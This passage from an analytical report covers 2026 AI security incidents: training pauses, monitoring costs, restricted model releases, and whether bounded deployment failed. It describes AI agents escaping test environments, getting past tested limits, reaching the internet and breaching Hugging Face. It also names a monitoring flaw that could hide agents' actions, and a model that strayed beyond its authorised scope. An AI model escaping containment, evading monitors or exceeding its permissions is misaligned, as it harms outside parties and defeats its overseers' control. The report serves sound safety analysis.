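| Anthropic, from 23 July | Cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Full cybersecurity functions, except for a small group of testers | No end date announced at launch |
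| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A public release planned for October | Shelved |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for either. Fortune reported that smaller training runs and tests continued during the August restrictions. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. The two-week pause evidently didn't delay that release much.

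The September pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it had resumed training and internal use of its leading models. OpenAI now trains them without internet access.

The August and September pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year. If every developer stopped for that long, the delay would cost about 4% of a year's GDP, at the rate in Sytsma's median simulation. When only one company pauses, its rivals keep working, so society loses much less, though the company may fall behind them.

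Monitoring uses computing power continuously. OpenAI estimates that its new system uses about 20% as much as the model activity it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing power, a company that monitored everything could do about 83% as much work. This is a noticeable loss, but it provides oversight without requiring a person to approve each action.

Anthropic's restrictions were also temporary. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes a temporary halt in training, and Anthropic wrote in a post on 31 August that it had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Some of the lost work was safety research, because developers use cybersecurity tests to learn which safeguards a new model needs.

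The restrictions on Astra could hurt its customers more than the pauses did. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability "Critical" under its safety rules, and Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber functions. Those functions can also help defenders. When Hugging Face was investigating the July attack, the safeguards on commercial AI services couldn't distinguish its investigators from attackers, so the company switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and reconstructed about 17,600 events. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access. Basing authority on who the user is can recover some of the lost benefit, but a defender has to be in the programme before an attack to gain much from it.

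The loss from withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to estimate. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Customers lost whatever it would have added to the models they already had. OpenAI evidently thought narrow permissions alone wouldn't solve the problem. If those permissions were certain to hold, customers would have lost less from a restricted release than from no release.

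### Whether bounded deployment failed or was never properly tried

People can read these events as evidence that limits stop working as AI becomes more capable. One of the investigators of the July attack, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. The agents got past limits that OpenAI had tested, then did so again after a repair. OpenAI's later work somewhat supports this view. Before it resumed training in October, it had teams of agents attack its strengthened defences, and they still escaped their environments and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring.

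The other reading is that the companies had not seriously tried to keep these systems within limits. Anthropic hadn't checked whether its test network was closed. OpenAI ran its tests without the monitoring and other safeguards it used elsewhere, and failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same test. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

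Both of OpenAI's claims warrant some caution. If each agent acted independently, a hundredfold reduction would turn 700 attackers into seven, who could still do harm. But most agents joined because others were already there, so with so few the attack might never have started. OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight, and a warning helps only if someone acts on it, whereas the staff who investigated the June alert let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

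Carelessness explains Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's September escape well, but it explains only part of the July attack, because even a careful company can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about. A company can still limit how far an intruder gets after the first failure, but OpenAI had left its agents a shared service through which one agent's success could spread to hundreds of others. For agents this capable, a list of permissions no longer seems enough without separate barriers behind it and someone ready to shut the system down.

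OpenAI's defences since October have had something closer to a proper test. The company says its attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, and corrected versions have since been released. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses METR and Redwood found in its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified the fixes.
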